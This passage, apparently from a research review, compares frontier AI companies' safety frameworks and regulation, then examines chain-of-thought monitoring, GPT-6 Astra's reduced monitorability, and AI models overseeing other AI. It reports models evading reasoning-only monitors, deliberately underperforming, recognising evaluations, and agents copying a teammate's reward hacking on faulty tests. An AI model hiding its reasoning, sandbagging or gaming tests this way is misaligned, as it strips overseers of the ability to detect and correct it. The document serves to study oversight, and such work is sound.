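| Anthropic, April 2026 | Let its trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers | None in the change log | Stronger |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Ruled that the AI research threshold isn't met if overall progress is steady or slowing | The threshold should mark the start of dramatic self-improvement | Narrower |
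| Anthropic, July 2026 | Guaranteed fully unredacted Risk Reports to at least 200 employees, no longer to all regular staff | Some information is too sensitive to share widely in a growing company | Weaker |

Google's April revision is harder to classify on misalignment. The previous version treated misalignment as a separate risk with its own critical levels, though the GovAI reviewer calls that part exploratory. The new version merges it with AI research and gives it a tracked level. A model may now get attention earlier, but with a lower standard of proof.

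Anthropic's February rewrite caused the most argument. Anthropic called the previous version, its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks acceptable. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that the original policy committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time. The February version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

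Anthropic called this a collective action problem. It argued that if one careful company stopped while others continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen.

Two weeks before it rewrote the policy, Anthropic (2026) said it was increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had crossed the old threshold for AI research. Crossing it would have required the company to identify the main misalignment risks and explain how it had mitigated them. The old rules were therefore close to being tested when Anthropic changed them. This doesn't show that it changed them to avoid the requirement, and it had already begun publishing reports on sabotage risk.

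*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the rewritten policy, points out that Anthropic could always revise its policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that the change broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. Both seem right, since people had treated the policy as binding even though Anthropic had reserved the right to change it. This matters to anyone using frameworks as evidence of consensus, because a company's promises can change much faster than expert opinion does.

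### How outsiders have scored the frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) grades the same twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It gives a score and reasons for each company on each criterion. Stelling, Murray and their colleagues work or have worked at SaferAI, an organisation that studies AI risk management.

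Scores ranged from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, with a median of 18%. The study also calculated the score a company would get if it matched the best company on each criterion.

| Area | Best practice combined | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Governance: who decides and who checks | 75% | 20% |
| Treatment: safeguards and monitoring | 54% | 21% |
| Identification: finding the risks | 47% | 16% |
| Analysis: setting limits and measuring against them | 39% | 17% |
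| Overall | 54% | 18% |

Even a framework assembled from the best parts of all twelve would score only 54%. Stelling and colleagues found that safeguards against loss of control were "vastly underdeveloped" and that companies typically described research directions rather than measures they would take. This is probably their most important finding for the claim of consensus, because it suggests that in 2025 most companies had no settled method to agree on.

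The percentages themselves are less informative. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that their scores reflect whether a commitment is present rather than how good it is, that the scoring involves judgement, and that documents may not match practice. A company could write an excellent framework and ignore it, or take precautions that it never writes down. (Whether companies keep their commitments is a separate question, which needs outside evidence.)

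The yardstick has other problems. It comes mainly from earlier work led by Siméon Campos, who is also one of the graders. Many of the criteria overlap with practices from the 2023 survey by Schuett and colleagues, so a high score would partly repeat that survey's result rather than confirm it. The overall figure of 54% is almost exactly the unweighted average of the four area scores, which suggests the areas count equally. If so, a company could gain as much by improving its committees as by improving its safeguards.

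A deeper disagreement is whether companies should specify safeguards in advance. Stelling and colleagues give companies credit for doing so because outsiders can then check whether they followed through. Anthropic has argued that fixed lists of controls for future models are too rigid, since nobody yet knows in detail which ones will work. That is a reasonable engineering argument, but in making it Anthropic effectively admits that no agreed method exists. If a company can choose its safeguards late, outsiders also have little to hold it to until then.

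### What European and Californian law require

The EU's AI Act places duties on developers of general-purpose AI models that pose systemic risks. Developers can show that they comply by signing a Code of Practice, which requires them to give their frameworks to the EU's AI Office. For each systemic risk, they must define measurable tiers of model capability. At least one tier must be above the model's current level, so that the company decides in advance what would count as more dangerous. The Code names four risks that every signatory must address: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

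California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework. They must describe how they set thresholds for catastrophic risk and how they manage risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. That last requirement makes SB 53 one of the few laws to deal with control in the narrow sense. A company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

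A company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what would count as a violation. The law lets each company choose most of its framework's content, which creates an awkward incentive to promise less so that there is less to violate.

Anthropic and OpenAI now have separate documents for these laws. OpenAI (2026) says its Preparedness Framework remains the foundation and includes practices that go beyond legal requirements. The GovAI reviewer thought separate documents were unnecessary and tentatively welcomed Google's decision to keep one. When the documents are separate, a company's best-known policy may not be the one regulators would enforce.

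### How much of the similarity is independent judgement?

The companies' frameworks all grew out of an idea that METR introduced in 2023. Anthropic published its first policy that September. In May 2024, 16 companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish frameworks, and four more joined later. Google says a wider discussion informed its framework, and it cites documents from Anthropic, OpenAI and METR.

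Anthropic wanted other companies to copy responsible practices. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls this a "Race to the Top" and says companies would join it partly to attract the best staff. If that strategy works, companies will come to resemble one another even if they haven't each investigated the question themselves. Copying a sensible practice is often wise, but twelve companies that copied it don't provide twelve independent opinions.

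Companies and governments also influence each other. GovAI writes that the early frameworks served as a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. Those laws then shaped the next round of frameworks. So when a law and a company's policy agree, one may simply be based on the other.

OpenAI's treatment of persuasion shows the effect of law most clearly. When OpenAI dropped persuasion from its safety framework in April 2025, it argued that the danger didn't meet its criteria. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this unconvincing. Thirteen months later, OpenAI's legal framework had a tier for harmful manipulation, and its four tiers match the four risks in the EU Code. OpenAI may have changed its mind about the danger, but the Code is enough to explain the new tier.

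The same caution applies to loss of control. In December 2025, only two of the five companies, Google and xAI, named it or misalignment as a danger in their frameworks. By mid-2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had added it in some form, but the two additions are not equally strong evidence of growing agreement. OpenAI put it in the document it wrote to meet legal requirements, which is weak evidence of what its experts think. Anthropic's addition is better evidence of its own judgement because it is in a voluntary policy.

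Independent judgement is easiest to see where the companies differ. Anthropic and Google chose different thresholds for a misaligned model, attached different consequences to them, and gave rivals' behaviour different roles in their frameworks. No law or shared template settled these points.

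## The dispute over monitoring a model's written reasoning

Google's framework and OpenAI's safeguards for GPT-6 Astra both include chain-of-thought monitoring. Few control methods, if any, have had such visible support from rival companies. In July 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and several independent institutes jointly recommended it. Fourteen months later, some of them publicly disagreed about whether OpenAI was putting it at risk.

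### Why written reasoning can reveal intentions

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. It chooses each token by running everything written so far through a stack of layers, and it can do only a limited amount of thinking in one run. Hashim explains in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (2026) that a model gets past this limit much as a person does with a hard maths problem, by writing down an intermediate result and continuing from it. On a hard enough task, some of the thinking has to pass through the text. If a model had to work out a complicated plan for sabotage, a monitor would have a chance to read the plan.

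*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, by Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (March 2025), describes tests in which one model read another's chain of thought during coding tasks to look for reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored. Reading the chain of thought could be far more effective than watching only what the model did, even when the monitor was the weaker model.

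A model's written reasoning is useful for monitoring only if the model doesn't learn to disguise it. Pachocki explains in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that OpenAI rewards models for the results of their reasoning and tries not to judge the reasoning itself, so that training gives them no direct incentive to hide a bad motive. If developers punished models for writing down bad intentions, the models might stop writing them down and misbehave anyway. OpenAI hid this reasoning from users of its first reasoning model partly to avoid pressure to clean it up.

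Models also used to be bad at keeping information out of their reasoning. Korbak (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, said they struggled to do so even when told to. Korbak considered it lucky that models reason in ordinary language at all.

### Five conditions for a useful monitor

*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) lists five conditions that have to hold and proposes something companies could report for each.

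| Condition | How it can fail | What companies would report |
|---|---|---|
| The model writes out its reasoning and needs to do so | It does more of its thinking internally | Access for qualified outsiders to the raw text, and details of the model's architecture |
| People can read it | The text drifts into a compressed shorthand | A readability score from 0 to 4 |
| It is faithful, meaning that it reflects the computation behind the answer | The text justifies an answer the model had already reached, or has little to do with the real computation, or carries a hidden code | Results from several kinds of faithfulness test |
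| The monitor notices harm | The monitor is too weak, misled or cooperating with the model | The share of harmful behaviour that gets past it |
| The text adds something to watching actions alone | The actions give the model away anyway, or the text is too poor to help | Detection rates with and without the text |

Written reasoning can be unfaithful in different ways, so checking it takes several tests. Researchers can put a hint in a question and check whether the model's reasoning mentions using it. They can alter part of the reasoning to see whether the answer depended on it. They can also reword the reasoning without changing its meaning. If the model then does worse, the original wording may have contained hidden information.

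The last condition depends on the kind of harm. If an agent deletes a company's files, a monitor can detect that from the agent's actions. But if a model deliberately does badly on a safety test, its wrong answers look just like honest mistakes, and its written reasoning may be the only sign that it could have done better. The second case matters a lot for control because developers use such tests to decide which safeguards a model needs.

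### What 41 researchers agreed on

In the July 2025 position paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and 39 co-authors described monitoring a model's written reasoning as imperfect, like every other known way of overseeing AI, and expected some misbehaviour to go unnoticed. They still thought it promising enough to recommend more research and investment, as a supplement to existing safety methods.

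They also asked developers to do three things, according to TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026):

- build standard tests of monitorability
- publish the results, methods and limitations in system cards
- weigh monitorability alongside capability when deciding whether to train or deploy a model

They called the opportunity fragile because ordinary development decisions could end it. In a talk that November, Korbak listed four threats. A model's reasoning could drift away from readable English. Developers could train on the reasoning directly, or affect it indirectly by training on something else. They could also switch to designs where the model reasons in internal numbers instead of words.

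FirstPrinciples called the paper "a rare moment of consensus in AI". The agreement was more specific than most of what the surveys found, since the paper named a method and identified what could make it stop working. But the paper asked developers only to consider monitorability or weigh it against other factors, so a company could do this conscientiously and still release a model that was harder to monitor than its previous one.

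Developers acted on some of the requests. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* introduced a set of tests in December 2025. In March 2026, OpenAI became the first developer to report in a system card how much reading the chain of thought helps a monitor. In April, *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) released most of the datasets for OpenAI's tests.

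### Does the text have to be a true explanation?

In the same month as the position paper, Barez and colleagues published *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*. They argued that a model can produce a plausible account of its reasoning that leaves out or misrepresents what led to its answer. Such an account could mislead a monitor as well as anyone who treats it as an explanation.

Emmons and colleagues made the main counter-argument, also in July 2025. They argued that the written reasoning only has to let a monitor detect misbehaviour, which doesn't require a complete or fully faithful account. A dishonest employee's notes, for example, might misrepresent his motives and still mention the money he took. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) summarises the argument as a distinction between reasoning that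 justifies an answer afterwards and reasoning that the model uses to reach it.

The two positions conflict less than their titles suggest. Someone who wants to know why a model rejected a loan application needs a faithful explanation, while a security team may need only a warning that something is wrong. Yoshua Bengio signed both the position paper and the paper by Barez and colleagues without contradicting himself.

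Li and colleagues tested whether evidence for one property tells you about the other. In their first study, a jury of three AI models judged whether another model's analysis of a piece of code's security was correct, partially correct or incorrect. The jury saw the code, the model's reasoning and final answer, and the correct answer. For one of the three models being judged, the jury was right in 42% of cases, while always answering "correct" would have been right in 53%. Across all three, it labelled only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect. Yet there was some evidence that the reasoning was connected to what happened inside the model. Altering a related internal signal changed 15 of 59 verdicts, compared with 5 to 11 for random alterations.

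In their second study, a monitor could detect whether a hint from a supposed authority had changed a model's answer, but seven analyses of the model's internals couldn't isolate how the hint changed it. A simple rule based only on the final answer did just as well as the monitor, so the result provides little evidence about the value of reading the reasoning.

These experiments support the point that researchers shouldn't infer one property from the other. They are weaker evidence about monitoring for bad intentions, because checking a technical argument about computer security is different from, and probably harder than, noticing a plan to cheat.

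Faithfulness still matters for some kinds of monitoring. Detecting hidden influences on a model's answers requires more faithful reasoning than detecting a plan. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a test on health questions in which OpenAI changed the prompt in a way that shifted the model's answers. Astra's reasoning often presented those answers as if the model had reached them independently, so a monitor could hardly tell that the change had influenced them.

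### What OpenAI disclosed about GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. OpenAI reported that the model was better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and that it showed "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability".

To measure this, OpenAI had a second model answer questions about what Astra had done. This monitor saw only the chain of thought, only the actions and outputs, or everything. OpenAI's score, g-mean², multiplies the share of positive cases that the monitor identifies by the share of negative cases that it correctly clears. A monitor with rates of 90% and 80% scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores zero.

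UK AISI ran separate tests, which OpenAI published in the same system card.

| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Flags for serious misbehaviour in 54,218 simulated coding tasks | 73 | 34 |
| Monitor's score from reasoning alone | Higher | Lower at most lengths of reasoning |
| Monitor's score from actions alone | Lower | Higher |
| Followed instructions about the form of its reasoning (OpenAI, medium-length reasoning) | 16.1% | 60.9% |
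| Followed such instructions (UK AISI) | 48% | 93% |
| Length of maths problem it solves half the time without written reasoning (UK AISI) | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |

The rows about following instructions measure controllability, meaning how well a model can change its written reasoning when told to. Researchers might tell a model to reason only in lowercase letters, for example, or to avoid certain words. Following these instructions is harmless in itself, but a model that can do so might also be able to keep incriminating information out of its reasoning.

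The last row shows how much Astra can do without writing anything down. This measure rose almost ninefold, although UK AISI warned that the figure may be too high if Astra had seen some of the problems in training. UK AISI also found Astra's written reasoning more compressed than its predecessor's, but still generally understandable.

Most of the drop in monitorability came from Astra's chains of thought being shorter and more often empty or nearly empty. When they were longer, most of the gap disappeared. The better score for actions was only partly good news, because in one test Astra did better simply by being worse at hiding what it had done.

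OpenAI also ran tests in which it told the model to misbehave without getting caught. Astra was much better than Sol at getting past monitors that read only its reasoning. Monitors that could also see its actions caught nearly all of the sabotage in most tests, though OpenAI's everyday system didn't always treat the sabotage as urgent. The main exception was deliberate underperformance, which OpenAI concluded it probably couldn't reliably catch. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide complicated reasoning inside innocent-looking text.

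### Can the alignment results make up for this?

OpenAI said that Astra's better alignment results made it confident in releasing the model. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a critical commentary, objects that some of those results came from reading Astra's chain of thought. If the reasoning has become less informative, the results could have improved partly because the monitor missed more misbehavior.

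This objection is reasonable, but the difference to be explained is large, with 34 serious flags for Astra and 73 for Sol. If the monitor caught 90% of Sol's serious misbehaviour, there would be about 81 cases in total. For Astra to have misbehaved just as often, the monitor would have had to catch only 42% of Astra's cases. That seems unlikely for behaviour such as deleting data or disabling a monitoring system, since those actions are visible. A rate that low is much more plausible for deliberate underperformance, so the flags are weak evidence about that problem.

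Another difficulty is that Astra often seemed to recognise tests. Apollo Research, a safety organisation that tested Astra before release, found that the model mentioned being evaluated in 41% of samples at one setting, compared with 28% for an older OpenAI model. Apollo did not consider low rates of misbehaviour under these conditions substantial evidence of alignment or misalignment. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a caution to the system card that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

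OpenAI therefore had decent evidence that Astra behaved better in the situations OpenAI tested, but was less able than before to check whether it also behaved better in others. Alignment and monitoring are each supposed to protect against failures in the other, but OpenAI used the improvement in alignment to justify accepting weaker monitoring.

### The reports about Astra's architecture

Two days before the release, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* had started a separate argument by reporting that a new technique had improved Astra's performance but meant the model would reveal less of its thinking.

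The technique, called recurrent depth or a looped transformer, sends information through the same group of layers several times before the model writes its next token. Kahn (2026) reported in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future…* that in some studies, models using it matched ordinary models' performance with 50% to 90% less computing power. But nobody can read what happens in the extra loops. With enough loops, a model could do most of its reasoning in internal numbers that researchers call "neuralese", and a monitor could learn very little from the chain of thought.

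According to Hashim, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research thought the change might be the worst thing yet to happen to AI safety and security, if the report was accurate. Greenblatt noted that Astra's hidden reasoning appeared limited, and mainly feared that OpenAI would increase it later. Buck Shlegeris, also of Redwood, was "extremely concerned" for the same reason. Both were reacting to a news report, before OpenAI had published its own results.

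Pachocki replied on 2 September that he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting". He said that the depth of OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Depth here means roughly the number of calculations a model must do one after another before it writes something. By his account, Astra does at most about twice as many as GPT-4, a 2023 model, which is far from the hidden reasoning that critics feared.

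It is less clear what OpenAI has confirmed about the technique itself. Kahn reported that Pachocki and several colleagues said the company had limited its use of looped transformers, which implies that it used them. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* said that OpenAI disputed the original report, and that Astra's tendency to write out less of its reasoning was not intentional. OpenAI mentioned "architectural changes" in the system card but did not describe them. Davies and Bearman concluded that OpenAI had not categorically confirmed the design.

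Some critics softened after Pachocki's reply. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, called it "great news" that the architecture was less bad than he had assumed. His colleague Daniel Kokotajlo thanked Pachocki for keeping the depth low but warned that other companies might go further. Greenblatt remained worried for another reason, writing after the release that Astra seemed able to solve hard competition maths problems "entirely in its head", according to Semafor's *Astra kicks off AI monitoring debate* (2026).

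Pachocki, Greenblatt, Shlegeris and Kokotajlo had all signed the July 2025 paper, and all still believed that monitorability was valuable. They disagreed about how much of it OpenAI had given up and whether the company could be trusted not to give up more.

### Why monitorability fell

Pachocki gave a fuller answer on 6 September. In the essay, Pachocki wrote that OpenAI's ability to rely on chain-of-thought monitoring was "progressively diminishing", and blamed three developments:

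- Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, other AI systems and tools. Developers have to supervise many of those messages, which makes it harder to leave the reasoning alone.
- Models have become better at reasoning about their own reasoning and changing it.
- Better pretraining has made models much smarter even when they write nothing down.

None of these is the architecture that alarmed the critics. In the system card, OpenAI said it was "quite confident" that architectural changes did not explain the increase in controllability. It was also fairly confident that it had not put significant direct training pressure on the chain of thought.

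*Astra is hard to monitor* disputes this explanation because the decline was larger than earlier trends suggested. OpenAI's own work offers some support for this. In March 2026, OpenAI found that models were bad at controlling their reasoning, and that more training after pretraining quickly made them worse at it. OpenAI called this good news for monitoring. Astra instead got better at controlling its reasoning during reinforcement learning, and OpenAI was still investigating why when it released the model.

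The commentary also points out that OpenAI's explanation would be the worse one for everybody, because companies can abandon a risky architecture but are unlikely to stop making their models more intelligent.

OpenAI returned to the question in November with *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), which Pachocki co-wrote. The paper found that better pretraining and some architectural changes help models reason without writing. It also found that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase models' ability to control their chains of thought. The researchers called these two abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but concluded that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their chains of thought. So the critics were right that architecture can matter, but the findings don't show that it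 mattered much for Astra.

The finding complicates Pachocki's proposal to limit AI by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects evidence that models with better perplexity can do more without written reasoning, so a limit on perplexity might help to preserve monitoring. But Kaplan had warned that such a limit would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which can make it easier for a model to control its written reasoning. Nobody has shown which effect would be larger.

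The decline may also be partly reversible. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, added a stage of training that rewards a model when its chain of thought is informative about its output. They tried it on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor in different ways, and monitorability improved in all three. However, these were small-scale research models, and the method requires training on the reasoning, which OpenAI has tried to avoid. Bakker and Anwar argue that their method avoids the usual danger because it doesn't reward the model for satisfying a monitor.

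### What Anthropic and Google disclosed

OpenAI was not the only company to report problems. The table below is based mainly on Davies and Bearman, who reviewed disclosures up to mid-October, so it leaves out Claude Mythos 5.2.

| | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5.1 | Google DeepMind, Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | "Substantial decrease" in monitorability | Concerns similar to OpenAI's | "More challenging" to monitor than past models |
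| Control over its reasoning | Much greater than its predecessor's | Slightly greater than an earlier Mythos model's, with the most effective prompt | No greater than Gemini 3.1 Pro's at the same length |
| Faithfulness | Lower in some situations | Some unfaithful reasoning in Anthropic's recent models, but less in the more powerful ones | No systematic results in its safety reports |

Google also described Gemini's reasoning as "legible, informative, and free of spontaneous obfuscation".

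The table mostly compares each model with its own predecessors, so OpenAI's model may not be the hardest to monitor even though its disclosure sounds the most alarming. According to *Astra is hard to monitor*, Claude models used to have much more control over their reasoning than OpenAI's models did, and Astra has now caught up. A slight increase in control from a high level can leave a model as hard to monitor as a large increase from a low one. The commentary suggests that Claude models' greater control may have come from Anthropic accidentally training on the chain of thought, which the company had disclosed.

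All three companies had reported some difficulty by autumn 2026. They used different tests and definitions, so an outsider can't use the results to tell whose model is easiest to monitor.

### What the audit found

Davies, who did the work on a research fellowship in Cambridge, and Bearman, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, wanted to make such comparisons possible. They started with 21 items that companies could report and scored each on five qualities, such as how informative it would be and whether outsiders could check it. About ten researchers commented on the highest-scoring items. Davies and Bearman then chose at least one for each of the five conditions and checked what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had published.

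All three companies got full marks on only one of the five items, showing how much the chain of thought adds to monitoring actions. They got "partial" on the other four: outside access, readability, faithfulness and detection.

Davies and Bearman write that reporting all five indicators is feasible because at least one developer has reported each, but they count partial reports. By their own marks, no company has fully reported four of the five, so the audit doesn't yet show that full reporting is practical.

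The companies also differ in ways the identical marks don't show. Google got the same "partial" for faithfulness as the others, even though it doesn't systematically test for it in its safety reports and had covered the subject only in separate research. Even in the one area with full marks, the companies can't be compared fairly because each measures the benefit on different tasks.

Access to raw reasoning is probably the most important gap, since outsiders can't check the other results without it. Companies have reasons to withhold it, since competitors could train their own models on it and it sometimes contains dangerous information that the final answer leaves out. Davies and Bearman therefore propose giving it only to qualified groups, such as governments and accredited researchers. There are precedents, including METR's review of raw reasoning from several companies' internal models.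 Greenblatt, who took part in the outside investigation of the Hugging Face break-in in July, says raw reasoning was essential to that work too.

European rules may not close this gap. Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice must send the EU's AI Office a report on each model, with five random samples of inputs and outputs from every relevant test. TNW pointed out that inputs and outputs are what remains visible when a model stops reasoning in text.

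### How much decline is too much

Davies and Bearman see "significant consensus" among developers and researchers that monitorability is valuable and under threat. The evidence supports them, since even Astra's defenders said they were worried. One of them was Tomek Korbak, the first author of the 2025 paper, who was working at OpenAI when Astra came out.

The consensus doesn't extend to what a company should do when monitorability falls. OpenAI promised in the system card not to accept further degradation "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that alignment carries over to new situations, but didn't say where the limit was. Pachocki wants commitments like the companies' safety frameworks to become mandatory standards that outside auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce. Micah Carroll, also of OpenAI, called for companies to agree on shared bounds.

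A week after the release, Greenblatt and two colleagues made a more specific proposal, that companies report how long a computation their models can do without readable intermediate steps and have outsiders verify the figure. Companies would also publish a policy on which architectures could damage monitorability and what evidence would rule that out. Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan, who signed the 2025 paper, would go further by preserving readable reasoning through company commitments or possibly regulation, and requiring any developer who departs from it to show that monitoring hasn't suffered.

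These proposals would help if the main danger is that a company switches to hidden reasoning. They would do less about the causes that Pachocki emphasises, because a model with the same architecture can still learn to do more in each step. A limit on measured monitorability would cover both, but it would depend on tests that predict how a model behaves in real use. OpenAI told Astra to be more monitorable and, separately, to be less monitorable. The model only managed to become less monitorable, so a good test score could overstate how easy it would be to monitor if it later had a reason to hide something.

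## Whether AI systems can be relied on to watch other AI systems

A chain of thought is only useful for oversight if someone reads it, and at the largest AI companies that is usually another AI model. AI agents produce far more text than people can check. In September 2026, about 10,000 OpenAI agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about fluid flow, and wrote 130 billion tokens in 88 hours. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) roughly estimates that reading them all would take one person about 3,500 to 4,500 years, full-time.

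The same problem arises in everyday work. Anthropic's AI monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, or one to two in every thousand, and people read about 50 of those. Pistillo and colleagues infer that a person reads roughly one in every one to two million transcripts on the company's most-used internal platform. Sorting the flags also takes AI. If one harmless transcript in a thousand set off a false alarm, Anthropic would have 50,000 to 100,000 false alarms to sort each week.

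The 50 transcripts also come from those that monitors flagged, so people who read them can find false alarms but not what the monitors missed.

### Weak overseers and strong ones

Researchers often class a model as trusted because it is weak. Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026), in *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, describe AI control as using weaker models to oversee a strong untrusted one, and say that researchers trust the weaker models "precisely because they are less capable". Weakness is a reason to think that the overseer won't plot against its developer, but no reason to think that it will notice when another model does.

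A strong model is more likely to understand what the agent is doing, but developers can't rule out that the model would itself undermine oversight. To trust it, they need evidence that it is aligned, even though control was supposed to work without assuming alignment. That evidence is also hard to get. Pistillo and colleagues report that standard alignment tests recently failed to distinguish deployed models from models that researchers had deliberately trained to be misaligned.

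A strong overseer may also share the agent's faults, especially if it is a copy of the agent or a closely related model. Suppose, for illustration, that each of two monitors misses 10% of harmful actions. If their errors are independent, only 1% of harmful actions get past both. If the second monitor misses 80% of what the first one misses, 8% get past both, so the second monitor adds little. *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (2026) cites evidence that language models make the same mistakes far more often than they would if their errors were independent.

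Using models from different companies may improve oversight. Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues had small models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google rate 50 records of an agent's work, half of which contained sabotage. On the sabotage records, the scores that groups of three agreed on after discussion were more accurate than the average of separate ratings. On two other tasks, counting disks in a jar and reviewing scientific papers, groups of copies of one model gained nothing from discussion. The researchers didn't test such groups on the sabotage records, so the case for variety in oversight is partly inferred from the other tasks.

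More capable models aren't necessarily better overseers. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) tested nine models as monitors on a task that a 20-line program could do as well as possible. On average, the models performed near chance. Several frontier models were among the worst, and the size of the shortfall had no detectable link to capability. The same models scored almost 100% when given instructions on what to compare. Such instructions could help with dangers that developers already know about, but developers can't write them for kinds of sabotage they haven't thought of.

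### What the two sides dispute

Developers make fairly modest claims for AI monitors. OpenAI's monitoring is meant to let people intervene before an incident escalates, according to its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026). OpenAI relies mainly on alignment, as described earlier, but also values monitoring for showing where alignment needs more work. Pistillo and colleagues quote OpenAI's caution that the AI classifiers it uses to block risky actions "should not be treated as a guarantee of security".

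The dispute is about what happens when AI review replaces human review, since an extra layer of protection is hard to object to. Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research argue that companies are gradually handing AI systems the work of AI development, then the review of that work, and eventually the decisions. They fear that a misaligned agent could influence how its successors are trained and tested, and that each generation would pass its faults to the next, including to systems that might become overseers.

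Apollo tests monitors for OpenAI and Anthropic, so it could benefit from stricter requirements. But the figures on how little humans review come from the companies themselves.

The 2026 Singapore Consensus expresses much of the same concern. It notes that nobody has verified the alignment of AI overseers, and says that the growing use of AI inside companies makes the problem worse. This use already makes it harder for companies to tell whether their own oversight works. The paper also says that "human agency and involvement is essential".

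They don't say how much involvement is enough, and a person who approves whatever an AI recommends adds little. In a trial that Pistillo and colleagues cite, people chose the option that their AI agent had secret instructions to favour 86% of the time. Some of them would presumably have chosen it anyway, so the figure overstates the agents' influence, but it still suggests that human approval is unreliable as a final check.

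Companies also have a strong incentive to do what the Singapore contributors warned about and use better oversight methods to build systems too capable for people to monitor. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company is delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems. Pistillo and colleagues quote another Anthropic report, which found that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. If AI systems could remove all of that waiting, the sessions would finish up to five times as fast. Not all of the waiting is for review, but an AI reviewer could still make development both safer and faster, and it isn't clear which effect would matter more.

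### Overseers without goals

Yoshua Bengio's "Scientist AI" is an attempt to avoid the choice between weak and strong overseers by building a strong one that has no goals. Bengio and his co-authors wrote in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) that society might deploy powerful agents whether or not they thought it wise. A Scientist AI could check such an agent's actions, and could also look for dangerous tendencies while the agent was still in training. The Singapore contributors describe a cautious version, which would estimate the probability that an action violates any plausible interpretation of the safety rules. For example, if a rule against destroying records might also cover hiding them, this version would take the stricter reading into account.

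Such a system would be hard to build, and it is unclear how well it would work. Bengio and his co-authors wrote that more research was needed on whether the guardrail would guarantee safety, "especially if the agentic AI hides its goals or behaviors". They expected stronger guarantees to also require limits on how developers design the agent. More than a year later, the Singapore contributors still treated guarantees only as a possibility.

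Choosing a threshold would be difficult even if the estimates were accurate. Suppose the guardrail blocked every action with more than a one-in-a-million chance of serious harm. If agents took 50 million actions just below this limit, the expected number of serious harms would be about 50. A company that runs thousands of agents may therefore need a far stricter limit than one that seems safe for a single action.

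### Agents that copied a teammate's cheating

Any plan in which AI systems check each other assumes that when one goes wrong, the others won't follow. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested something close to this assumption in 17 experiments. Agents received programming problems in which one test expected the wrong answer, so correct code would always fail it. They could submit correct code anyway or report the faulty test, but the rules forbade writing code just to pass it.

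When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of everyone's submissions, 94% of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

That comparison probably exaggerates the teammate's effect, because agents may be more inclined to cheat on some problems than others, and those problems would also be the ones with cheats already on record. Vaid dealt with this by planting cheats in the record. The table shows the share of agents that cheated.

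| Model | No cheat in the record | One accepted cheat | Three accepted cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Luna's rate without any cheat in the record is much higher than 7%, probably because the record came with a sentence saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. In another experiment, that sentence alone led 30 of 68 agents to cheat.

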